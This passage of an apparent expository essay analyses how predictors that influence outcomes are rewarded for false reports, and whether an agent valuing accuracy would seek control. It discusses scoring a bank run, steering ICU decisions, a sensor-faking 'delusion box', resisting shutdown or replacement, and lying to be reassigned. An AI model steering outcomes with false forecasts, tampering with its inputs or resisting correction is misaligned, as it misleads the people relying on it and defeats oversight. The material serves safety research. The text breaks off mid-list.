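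The quadratic score is strictly proper, so it may seem odd that it rewards a false report. Its expected value is the earlier expression with $f(p)$ in place of the belief,

$$\lVert f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert p-f(p)\rVert^2,$$

with each term summed over both outcomes. The second term penalises inaccuracy. The first is larger when the outcome is more predictable, and without influence it is the same for every report, so only accuracy matters. Here the report changes both. Moving from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.006 in accuracy but raises the first term from 0.82 to 0.898. The predictor gives up a little accuracy to make a run more certain.

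When a report affects the outcome, strictly proper scoring rules that would otherwise lead a forecaster to give the same report recommend different ones. The term $k(i)$, an amount added to the score that depends only on the outcome, now also affects which report is best. Suppose the newspaper subtracts 0.06 from the quadratic score whenever there is a run. A report of 1 then earns 0.835 and a report of 0.03 earns 0.839, so the best report drops from 1 to about 0.03, and the probability of a run falls from 95 per cent to 8 per cent. The choice of that small number therefore has a large effect on whether the bank survives. To say what the predictor's implicit utility function is, an observer has to identify the exact scoring rule, including $k(i)$, though these details made no difference to the best report when the predictor could not affect the outcome.

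### Fitting the last round's data

The newspaper's engineers would probably retrain the system rather than search for a score-optimal report. They would publish a report, see how often runs follow at banks like this one, fit the system to that frequency, and publish again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. With a strictly proper score and plenty of data, the best fit to the last round is the frequency of runs in that round, so retraining replaces each report $p$ with $f(p)$.

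If the first report is 0.5, the next ones are 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410. After ten rounds the report is down to 0.12, and it settles at 0.1. If the first report is 0.7, the next ones are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and the reports settle at 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because the slope of $f$ near it is 1.225, so each round increases any small deviation by more than a fifth. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.4 and 0.64, so small deviations there shrink. The bank ends up with a 10 per cent chance of a run if the engineers start below 0.6, and a 90 per cent chance if they start above it.

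Retraining moves a predictor away from the score-optimal report. Suppose the first report gives a run a probability of 1. Runs follow 94.6 per cent of the time, so the engineers change the report to 0.946, which raises the score on their existing data from 0.892 to 0.898. But after the new report, only 92.6 per cent of such banks suffer a run, and the score falls to 0.862. Each further refit also improves the score on the existing data but lowers it once the new report is in use, until the report reaches 0.9 and the score 0.82.

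"It minimises loss" is therefore true of two processes that end in different places. One minimises loss in the world that the last report shaped, and the other minimises it in the world that the new report will shape. Perdomo and colleagues define both end points and show that, in general, neither implies the other.

The same split exists inside a single training run. Suppose a learner publishes a report, observes the outcome, and adjusts the report in the direction that would have scored better on that outcome. Under the quadratic score, the average adjustment is proportional to

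$$4\,(f(p)-p),$$

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. If the learner instead tries out different reports and keeps those that score well, it follows the slope of the whole expected score,

$$4\,(f(p)-p)+2f'(p)(2p-1).$$

At 0.9 the first expression is zero, while the second is about 1.02, so the second learner continues towards 1. The extra term is the learner's credit for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that common reinforcement learning methods include it, and that a search over learning algorithms can bring it in by accident if engineers keep the algorithm with the best total score. (Whether training on fixed records ever gives credit for influence is a question for "Does training for accuracy produce a system that pursues accuracy?")

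Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola, and if small changes in the predictor have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. When the prediction is a single probability evaluated with a strictly proper score, retraining converges if the slope of $f$ stays between some number above −1 and some number below 1.

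Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is stronger than that. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes through prominence. If the first prediction is 0, retraining raises it to 10 minutes, then 25, then 47.5, and the predictions keep growing without limit.

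Hardt's solution is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty $\delta$ times the square of the prediction to the loss. In his basic model, average watch time is $s+\beta h$, where $s$ is the part that doesn't depend on the prediction $h$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the influence. The next prediction is

$$h_{\text{next}}=\frac{s+\beta h}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta=1$, the predictions in the example approach 20 minutes. This is stable but inaccurate, since people who see a prediction of 20 watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20, or 40 minutes. If the influence is equally strong for every video, the predictions are still proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly. That may be enough for a platform that only needs a ranking, but not for a flood forecaster, whose readers need the probability itself. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this kind of penalty for their own purposes because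 it makes a scoring rule improper.

Hardt's model also lets us measure influence from just two rounds of retraining. In the unregularised example, the prediction first rises by 10 and then by 15, and the ratio of these changes, 1.5, is $\beta$. This works even if the predictions would never settle, but only if nothing else changes between rounds.

The simple function $f$ leaves out changes in a report's influence, which may happen in practice, especially if people notice that a predictor exaggerates. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the predictor, and retraining still converges in that model under suitable conditions. Loss of trust should also give a predictor less reason to exaggerate, because a newspaper that nobody believes can't start a bank run.

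### How far the best report is from the truth

A score-optimal report can be false even when the outcome responds only mildly to the report and there is a single fixed point. The bank run, by contrast, has three fixed points and responds fairly strongly. In a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with one choice of numbers, the probability of heads is $0.6+0.2p$, where $p$ is the reported probability. The only fixed point is 0.75, and reporting it earns an expected quadratic score of 0.625. A report of 0.833 makes the probability of heads 0.767 and earns 0.633.

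For two outcomes, one formula covers all these cases. It uses the convex curve $G$ from earlier, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score. If the score-optimal report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the functions are smooth, it satisfies

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The left-hand side is the error in the report. On the right, $f'$ is the strength of the influence, $G'$ is the gain from a more predictable outcome, and $G''$ measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors. For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is $f'(p)\,(p-\tfrac12)$. In the coin example, this is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067, the difference between 0.833 and 0.767.

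The error is zero only if the report has no marginal effect or $G$ is flat at that point, and for the quadratic score $G is flat only at a report of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. If $f$ is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly inside the range is both score-optimal and a fixed point. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point inside the range, there is a response that dampens the predictor's influence, has only that fixed point, and still makes some false report score better.

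The theorem doesn't cover reports of 0 and 1, which can be both optimal and true. If the newspaper reported a probability of 1 for a bank run, and the report made the run certain, the newspaper would earn a perfect quadratic score of 1 for an honest report that destroyed the bank.

Suppose that, after heavy rain, the chance of a flood is $0.9-0.5p$, because the town is more likely to open its channel after a higher report. The fixed point is 0.6, but the formula gives a score-optimal report of 0.575, which leads to a flood probability of 0.6125. Understating the danger improves the forecaster's score because the town does less, which makes the flood a little easier to predict. If the fixed point were below one half, the forecaster would overstate the danger instead, since that would make a dry day more certain. The distortion is only a few percentage points in this example, but it would leave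 the town worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes and the quadratic score, the highest-scoring report is off by at most $L/2$ if the slope of $f$ stays between $-L$ and $L$. In the coin example, where $L$ is 0.2, that limit is 10 percentage points. With the logarithmic score, it is about 4.5 points.

A designer can reduce the error further by choosing a rule for which $G''$ is much larger than $G'$. For example, if $G(p)=e^{Kp}$, the error is $f'(p)/K$. If the slope of $f$ is at most 0.5, setting $K=50$ keeps the error to at most one percentage point. But a small misreport near two-thirds then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near one half, so training on this score would barely reward a system for predicting well in the lower half of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a tight guarantee,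 the penalty for a misreport varies exponentially like this.

Even a perfect version of this remedy would leave the predictor to choose among fixed points. The exponential rule favours the highest one, so in the bank example the best-scoring report would be almost accurate and close to 0.9, while the mirror image of that rule would favour 0.1. Because $G$ is convex, a fixed point between two others never scores highest under a strictly proper rule.

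With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule there is some response to reports, no stronger than a given $L$, under which the best report has an error at least roughly proportional to $L$. With three outcomes, $G$ is a surface over a triangle of possible reports. A predictor that shifts its report along a contour of $G$ incurs only a small penalty for inaccuracy, and the outcome may become more predictable in response, which corresponds to a higher value of $G$. The designer can't make the penalty for these shifts large everywhere, because a contour that goes around much of the triangle has stretches that are nearly straight.

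Oesterheld and colleagues simulated these errors using invented functions $f$, not ones measured for a real forecaster. With two outcomes and a straight-line $f$, the worst error reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, the quadratic score can reward reporting certainty in an event whose probability is about 0.75. Above 0.5, the worst error shrinks because the report largely determines the event's probability, which makes most reports nearly accurate.

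They then drew 1,000 random linear responses for five outcomes, and the computation finished within the time limit for 948 of them. The score-optimal report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, and the distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. (With two outcomes, a distance of 0.1 on this measure would be an error of about seven percentage points.) The position of the fixed point mattered at least as much as the strength of the influence, and errors were larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability. These results show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example. They don't measure how large the errors of an actual flood or bank forecaster would be, because there is no reason to think that the responses of towns or depositors resemble randomly drawn linear ones.

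### Scoring only reports that nobody reads

One remedy is the counterfactual oracle described earlier, which earns a score only when its answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, write its reward as

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it. They assume the worst about the system, including that some answer would persuade its readers to release it. That answer earns nothing, because in every case where somebody reads it the reward is already fixed at 0. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the answer.

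They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the predictions stay hidden, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a prediction is public, investors react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70 per cent of the hidden-case profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learns only from hidden cases, and its error goes to zero in those but not in public cases. For example, the network predicts 6 for a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, but publishing the prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8.

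An accurate public prediction for this company would be 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Investors who want to know what the company will earn would prefer that figure, but the counterfactual oracle will never give it. By contrast, a town deciding whether to open the channel needs to know how likely a flood is if it does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise says that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead us to prevent what they predict.

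However, if the flood forecaster hides one report in a hundred, the town goes without a forecast on three or four mornings a year, and one of them may be the morning before a flood. Only those mornings provide new training data, so collecting a hundred examples would take almost thirty years. Hiding more reports would speed up the learning but leave the town without a forecast more often.

The question must also have an outcome to check when the report is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the report is hidden, somebody still has to try the treatment, or there is nothing to score the report against. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, its best answer is a prediction of a world where people have read the second oracle's report, so the prediction again depends on a report's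 effects.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real reader has to go without one. But the method depends on that model correctly predicting what would happen without the report, and there may be few real cases to check those predictions against.

### Making predictors compete

The other remedy is to accept that people will act on the predictions and ask for a separate prediction for each action they might take. An example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows why this is tempting but not enough by itself.

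An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No report can be accurate for these patients, because any report above 70 per cent leads to extra care, which makes the true figure 20 per cent, and any other report leaves it at 90 per cent. (There is no fixed point because $f$ jumps at 70 per cent.) Repeated retraining moves the prediction back and forth across the threshold forever.

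The report that scores best is exactly 70 per cent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Its quadratic score is 0.74. A report just above 70 per cent scores 0.18, and a report of 90 per cent scores −0.3, although either would trigger care that saves 70 of every 100 such patients.

Suppose the hospital asks for two predictions of a patient's risk of death, one with extra care and one without. Staff then choose the option with the lower predicted risk, and the predictor is scored only on that option. An honest predictor gives 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it. The patient gets extra care, and the expected score is 0.68. If the predictor instead gives 95 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it, staff withhold the extra care and the expected score rises to 0.82. Death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it, and the false prediction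 is never tested because the patient doesn't get extra care. Hudson builds on a 2010 theorem by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, A and B, A's score is

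$$S_A=s(p_A,q)-s(p_B,q),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper score, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their predictions for the option that the staff chose, and $q$ is the true distribution. If withholding care makes the outcome more predictable, that helps both predictors equally and cancels out. A can gain only by being more accurate than B.

The staff also need a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, they judge each option by the more favourable of its two predictions. Suppose both predictors tell the lie above, so that the staff withhold care and each predictor scores 0. If B switches to the honest prediction of 20 per cent with extra care, the staff provide the care. B then earns 0.68 on the underlying score and A earns −0.445, so B wins by 1.125. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own report. Overselling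 a bad option also fails, because the staff choose that option and the predictor that exaggerated loses to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can provide the incentive. If that is right, designers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

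The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. Real predictors differ in what they know, and Hudson leaves the theory of that case for future work. The incentive for honesty is also weak for options that nobody takes. If A says that 80 per cent of patients die without extra care, when the truth is 90, the staff still provide the care and A loses nothing. A hospital that wanted honest predictions for both options would have to choose at random some of the time, though Hudson shows that it could choose only among options it finds acceptable.

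The list of options also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, someone asks for a prediction about each restaurant but not about each dish, so the prediction can still influence what they order. "Extra care" may likewise cover many different treatments, and a gloomy prediction could affect which ones the staff try. A longer list reduces this influence, and in a step-by-step search the number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the number of options.

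Hudson also tested the method on a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions and outcomes. The training deliberately gave the predictors credit for their effect on the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the predictors became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all the actions, because they steered the decision towards actions that were easy to predict. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

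In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer and compared ways to train them out of it. One method stopped rewarding predictors for their influence on the outcome, much like retraining on historical data. Another scored two slightly different versions of the same predictor against each other, and it reduced the steering faster and further. The experiments are evidence that competition can remove an incentive to steer, but they don't show how often ordinary training would create one, because Hudson built it into the training on purpose.

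## Would a system that valued accuracy seek control of its surroundings?

People say that the flood forecaster "tries to be accurate". Suppose engineers deliberately build an agent that does. It plans ahead, has an explicit utility function equal to the total score of its forecasts, and can do things other than forecast. This agent certainly values accuracy, but it is less clear that it would gain by taking control of the gauges, the river or the people who could switch it off.

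### Instrumental convergence

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would take many of the same steps to reach them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes three of these steps. An agent would protect itself, because it can't maximise anything once it is destroyed. It would keep its utility function unchanged, because a successor with different aims would do worse as judged by its present function. It would also acquire resources such as computing power and energy, which help with almost any task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and people now call it instrumental convergence.

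Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and Bostrom called them "instrumental goals". Hibbard objects to both terms because such an agent has no goals beyond its utility function. It protects itself or gathers resources only when doing so raises its expected utility, so we have to check whether either would raise the expected utility of a system that valued accuracy.

Whether a system has a reason to protect itself depends on a detail of the scoring. Suppose the flood probability is 0.3 every morning, the system always reports it, and a hundred mornings remain. A system that maximises its total quadratic score has an expected score of 58 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. A system that minimises its total squared error would give exactly the same reports, but its expected loss is 21 if it keeps running and 0 if switched off, so it does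 better by being switched off. The total logarithmic score also favours shutdown, because its expected value is −61 if the system keeps running and 0 if it is switched off.

Apart from scale, the first two measures differ only in a constant added for each forecast. Like $k(i)$, this constant doesn't affect the best report, but it determines whether making more forecasts is good or bad. So someone who knows only that a system values accuracy can't tell whether it would resist being switched off.

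In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the general claim. Their agent lives in a finite world, can see which state the world is in, and always follows the best policy for the rewards assigned to the states. Suppose it can go left to a single dead end or right to a junction that leads to three others. It will stay forever in whichever dead end it reaches, and only its long-run reward matters. If someone draws the four dead ends' rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each dead end is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. The usual interpretation is that the dead end on the left represents the agent being switched off.

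The theorem extends this to more complicated worlds in which one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus others. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a far-sighted agent makes the choice that keeps more options open. This result is about most goals, so we can't infer from it what an agent with a particular goal will do. Suppose the dead end on the left is a sealed room with a steadily ticking clock, and the three on the right are valleys that flood unpredictably. An agent that wants only to predict what it observes goes left, even though it has fewer options there.

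The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence in 2024 by assuming that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices those desires would tend to favour. He found biases towards keeping one's present desires, leaving more options open for later, and leaving less to chance. He found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

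For random desires, the bias against chance is only a statistical tendency. It arises because a coin toss between two prizes can't be better than the better prize. Accuracy is more directly connected to chance, since an honest forecaster's expected score is highest when the outcome is certain. Even if Gallow is right about goals in general, the goal of accuracy could give an agent an unusually strong reason to make things predictable.

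### The prediction-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from 2011, describe an agent with a goal of this kind. It is a variant of AIXI, the idealised planner with unlimited computing power. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. If $h_{t-1}$ is the history before the step and $\rho$ gives the agent's probabilities, its utility for the step is

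$$u_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o_t=\arg\max_{o}\rho(o\mid h_{t-1}a_t),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it observes what it thought most likely, and it picks actions to maximise the expected number of correct predictions over the next $m$ steps. When Hutter embedded a predictor in his framework, the guess was itself the action and had no effect on the next bit. Here a fixed rule makes the guess, and the actions are separate from it and may change what the agent observes next.

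Ring and Orseau then give the agent access to a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),$$

where the agent chooses the function $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output the same symbol forever. The equivalent for a flood forecaster would be a splice in the gauge cable that plays a recording of a dry week.

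Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box. Such a predictor makes about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned the environment $q$, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose that the environments with a delusion box have a combined starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and the true environment has one of 1 in $2^{500}$. The agent then needs only about 10 errors to conclude that there is a box, compared with about 500 to learn everything about the world outside. Once it assigns a box a probability above one half, it programs a predictable sequence and never has to learn the rest.

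Ring and Orseau don't quite prove this. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that the arguments are incomplete despite their formal style. Ring and Orseau compare the expected utility of using the box with that of ignoring it for a similar agent that seeks reward, but not for the prediction-seeking agent, though this gap is easy to fill. Suppose the agent predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time without the box and thinks there is an even chance that the box exists. Programming the box then adds an expected 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, correct predictions per step, as long as the attempt doesn't reduce accuracy if there is no box.

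The other gap is how the agent would find the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that one exists. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, notes that even ordinary AIXI can explore too little to reach the best long-run behaviour. A prediction-seeking agent may have less reason to explore, since it would make more errors in unfamiliar places, so it might never find the box if its surroundings are already fairly predictable.

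How far ahead the agent plans also matters. Aslanides simulated a reward-seeking agent in a maze with one tile that made every later observation maximally rewarding. The agent searched for ordinary rewards until this tile came within its planning horizon of six steps. It then went straight to the tile, after which it had no reason to do anything useful.

### Scoring against the world

The delusion box works because Ring and Orseau's agent gets its utility from what it observes. Hibbard proposes basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead. For example, he is confident his dogs are in the kitchen although he can't see them, and he cares about the dogs in his model rather than what he currently sees. A device that showed him happy dogs would make his model worse without making the dogs any happier.

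One of Hibbard's examples is a prediction problem. The world has three switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which usually run through a cycle of seven patterns. At each step, $s$ has a 1 per cent chance of taking the opposite of its usual value. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it earns 1 whenever one of its outputs matches $r$. It can also overwrite what it sees.

Since $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$, an agent that keeps watching $s$ can match $r$ every time. If it overwrites its observations, it can't tell when the cycle has jumped, and it gradually loses track of $r$. Tampering therefore lowers its score. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples like this one but doesn't claim to prove it for a broad class of agents.

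If the agent's utility depends on whether its report matches the real river, it has no reason to splice the gauge cable, because a fake recording won't help. It still has a reason to control the river, because making the real river easier to predict will help. The example can't test for this because Hibbard made the three switches independent of everything the agent does, to keep the mathematics simple. A better-specified accuracy goal may be more dangerous in one respect, because the agent can no longer satisfy it by deceiving only itself.

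An agent that prefers to stay in a delusion box may have reason to protect it. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action and lets real observations through the box. Those observations would cause many errors, so the original agent has a reason to prevent the replacement. But it can't watch for threats while the box blocks its view, and it makes fewer correct predictions when it looks at the world.

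Suppose the agent plans over 1,000 steps and earns nothing once it is replaced. If it stays blind, it always predicts correctly but has a 0.1 per cent chance of being replaced at each step, so it expects about 632 correct predictions. If it watches for threats, it avoids replacement but predicts correctly only 90 per cent of the time, so it expects 900 and should keep watching. If the chance of replacement were only 0.01 per cent per step, it would expect about 952 correct predictions by staying blind, and should ignore the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent could have the same reason to do this.

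### Seeking knowledge instead

Ring and Orseau also define a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, evaluated once, $m$ steps in the future. The agent does best by reaching a history it initially thought improbable, because such a history rules out many possible worlds. It therefore seeks observations it can't predict, which the prediction-seeking agent avoids.

The delusion box is of little use to this agent. The agent already knows what the box will output, because it chose the output, so using the box can't help it work out which of the worlds with a box it is in. While it uses the box, $\rho(h)$ therefore can't fall below the combined probability of all those worlds. By looking at the outside world, it can rule out most of them and bring $\rho(h)$ down towards the probability of the true one alone. Ring and Orseau give this argument for an idealised version of the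 agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard adds that the argument holds only if the box can't generate random observations.

An agent can seek improbable observations without necessarily gaining knowledge. In a simulation by Aslanides, two agents whose utility rewarded unpredictable observations got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring. Television static would satisfy such an agent forever, even though it would soon have nothing left to learn from it. A third agent, rewarded for how much each observation changed its beliefs, explored normally.

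A knowledge-seeking agent still has a reason to seek control. Hibbard points out that such an agent is subject to instrumental convergence. It learns more if nobody switches it off, and it could use more computing power and better instruments. But it has no reason to make the river more predictable. "It cares about knowing the truth" could describe an agent that dams the river to avoid surprises or one that leaves the river alone and covers the valley with gauges.

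### What an agent would pay for a predictable world

A small example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an agent must forecast a fair coin, and its loss is minus the logarithmic score. With natural logarithms, the unit of this loss is called a nat. The best report is 0.5, and it costs 0.693 nats per step. The agent could move to a different process, one that gives the same result 99 per cent of the time. The best report there is 0.99, and its expected cost is

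$$-0.99\log 0.99-0.01\log 0.01\approx 0.056$$

nats per step. The move therefore saves about 0.637 nats per step, or 63.7 over a hundred steps. That is the most that the agent would pay to make the move if it takes effect from the next step.

The agent could make a false report, accepting a higher loss now in exchange for lower losses later. Suppose that reporting a 0.9 chance of heads would convince the engineers to reassign the agent to the more predictable process. This report has an expected loss of 1.204 nats, which is 0.511 more than an honest one. The agent would recover the difference on the next step, when it predicts the new process.

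How much the agent would pay depends on what its utility includes.

| What counts | Most it would pay, in nats |
|---|---|
| Only the current report | 0 |
| The next 100 reports | 63.7 |
| The next 100 reports, if the attempt works one time in ten | 6.4 |
| The next 100 reports, each scored against the long-run frequency for its process | 0 |

An agent that cares only about the current report won't give up anything to improve a later one, no matter how capable it is or how well it understands what would happen if the engineers reassigned it.

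The last row subtracts a baseline from the score, as forecasters often do. The baseline is the score of someone who knows only the long-run frequencies and so reports 0.5 for the coin and 0.99 for the other process. The agent can't do better than that on either, so its expected score is zero on both and it has no reason to move.

Suppose a river has a flood probability of 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest, and the gauges show which kind of day it is. The long-run frequency is 0.5, but an agent that reads the gauges beats the baseline by 0.368 nats per day on average. Over a hundred days, an agent scored this way would accept a penalty of up to 36.8 nats to leave either of the other processes for this river. Subtracting a baseline makes the agent prefer informative evidence to predictable outcomes, rather like the knowledge-seeking agent.

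Accuracy also has a ceiling. After the agent moves to the 99 per cent process, perfect foresight would save only another 5.6 nats over the remaining hundred steps, so it wouldn't give up more than that for any further control. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible has no such ceiling, because more resources always allow more paperclips. The ceiling limits what an agent can gain per forecast, but the total gain still grows with the number of forecasts. With a million forecasts to go, even a small improvement in predictability would save thousands of nats.

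### The dark room

Neuroscientists met the same problem in active inference, which treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, the same quantity as the agent's loss above. If creatures act to minimise surprise, critics asked, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Levine explains that an agent would do just this if it measured surprise against its own predictions, and describes two standard answers. Both appear in the formula that active inference uses to evaluate a policy $\pi$:

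$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The agent picks a policy with a low value of $\mathcal{F}$. The first sum measures how surprising each observation $x_t$ is under the goal distribution $g$. The second subtracts the information the agent expects to gain from each observation about the world's hidden state $z_t$.

Suppose a hungry creature's goal distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. In the dark room it never finds food, so its surprise measured against the goal distribution is 2.30 nats per step. In the kitchen it finds food 70 per cent of the time, so this surprise averages 0.76 nats. The creature goes to the kitchen, although its predictions would be perfect in the dark room and their average surprise in the kitchen would be 0.61 nats.

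Suppose the creature has no preference between the two observations, so $g$ gives each a probability of 0.5. The first term is then 0.69 whatever the creature does. But if switching on a lamp would show which of two equally likely states the world is in, the information term subtracts 0.69, so the creature switches on the lamp. Once it knows the state, looking again has no value unless the state changes.

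These are good answers for living creatures, which have needs besides accurate prediction, but they don't help with an agent that values accuracy alone. The goal distribution answers the objection by adding a preference about the world, and the information term adds a preference for learning. An agent with neither would still choose the dark room. Designers could add either preference, but they would then have to ask what it gives the agent a reason to do. For example, a creature whose goal distribution favours a body temperature of 37°C will change its surroundings by putting on a coat when it is cold.

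Just sitting in a dark room is fairly harmless. The worry is that an agent might seek control of its surroundings to make them dark, or to keep them dark when someone else wants the lights on.

### Choosing what to compute

So far the agent has had actions other than its forecasts because the engineers supplied them. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think. If he is right, a strong predictor may have such actions even if nobody supplies them. For example, a flood forecasting program with ten minutes to report might have to choose between calculating snowmelt upstream and calculating the tide downstream. The sensible choice is the calculation more likely to improve the report. A part of the program that chose on this basis would be taking internal actions for the sake of accuracy.

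*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) restates this argument and replies to it. The paper applies the argument to systems that learn to imitate people, which have to predict what a person would do. This version has an added premise, that most goals are best served by first gaining complete control over humanity. Its conclusion is that the part of the system that directs attention will notice this and act on it.

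Cohen and Hutter accept for the sake of argument that such a subroutine exists. Their first reply is that control is most useful for long-term goals, and making one accurate prediction is a short-term one. For example, taking over the valley wouldn't help a forecaster whose report is due in ten minutes.

Their main reply concerns how the subroutine would model the effects of its own actions, which it must do to choose between calculations. Cohen and Hutter compare two candidate models. In Model N, the subroutine's choices affect only the computation, and nothing matters after the computation produces its prediction. In Model M, the computation runs on a physical computer on Earth, and the choices may also affect the world around the computer.

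Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that their calculations don't disturb anything outside, and until the first accident there is no outside effect to observe. Model N is simpler, so the subroutine should favour it. If Model M takes 30 more bits to describe, and each bit halves a model's starting probability, the odds favour Model N by about a billion to one. The subroutine then has no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world, so it is unlikely to cause the first accident deliberately.

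A critic could answer that Model M adds no complexity, because to predict people well the system already needs a detailed model of Earth, which contains the computer that runs the system. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model of Earth includes only what the computer actually does. To choose between snowmelt and tides, the subroutine needs a prediction of what would happen under each choice, including the one it doesn't make. The model's physics doesn't specify how a hypothetical choice changes the state of the modelled computer, so someone has to add that specification, which makes Model M more complex.

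Model M is also too improbable to matter for a single forecast. On a question with two possible answers, even perfect foresight can reduce the subroutine's average loss by at most 0.69 nats. At odds of a billion to one against Model M, the expected gain from acting on it is less than a billionth of a nat.

The reply is persuasive for a sealed computation, but it depends on the subroutine's choices having no visible effects outside until the prediction is finished. Suppose the forecaster may request extra gauge readings before it reports. Each request sends a technician to the river, and the technician may warn the town or clear a blocked drain. If the forecaster learns from records of such requests, Model N no longer fits the evidence. The reply also depends on the subroutine having no stake in later forecasts. Otherwise, the effects of a published report would be relevant to its goal, and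 Model N would leave them out.

Cohen and Hutter make a related point about planning inside a predictor. To forecast the flood, the system may have to predict what the mayor will do, and therefore reproduce some of the mayor's reasoning about how to get the relief channel open. That reasoning could produce a complete plan, with phone calls and payments. The plan consists of values in the computer's memory, and the system uses it only to predict the mayor, although Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that such a planner would probably try to gain control. Nobody makes the calls unless another part of the system connects the plan to a telephone. The plan could still be harmful if the system displays it to someone who might follow it, but the system hasn't chosen it to change the river.

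### Four conditions

For accuracy to lead a system to control its surroundings, all of the following have to be true.

1. The system has a stake in later scores, meaning scores for outcomes that are still open when it acts. An agent that cares only about a result that is already settled would pay nothing to leave the coin. (A single forecast can meet this condition, as with the newspaper's prediction of a bank run, because the run comes after the report.)
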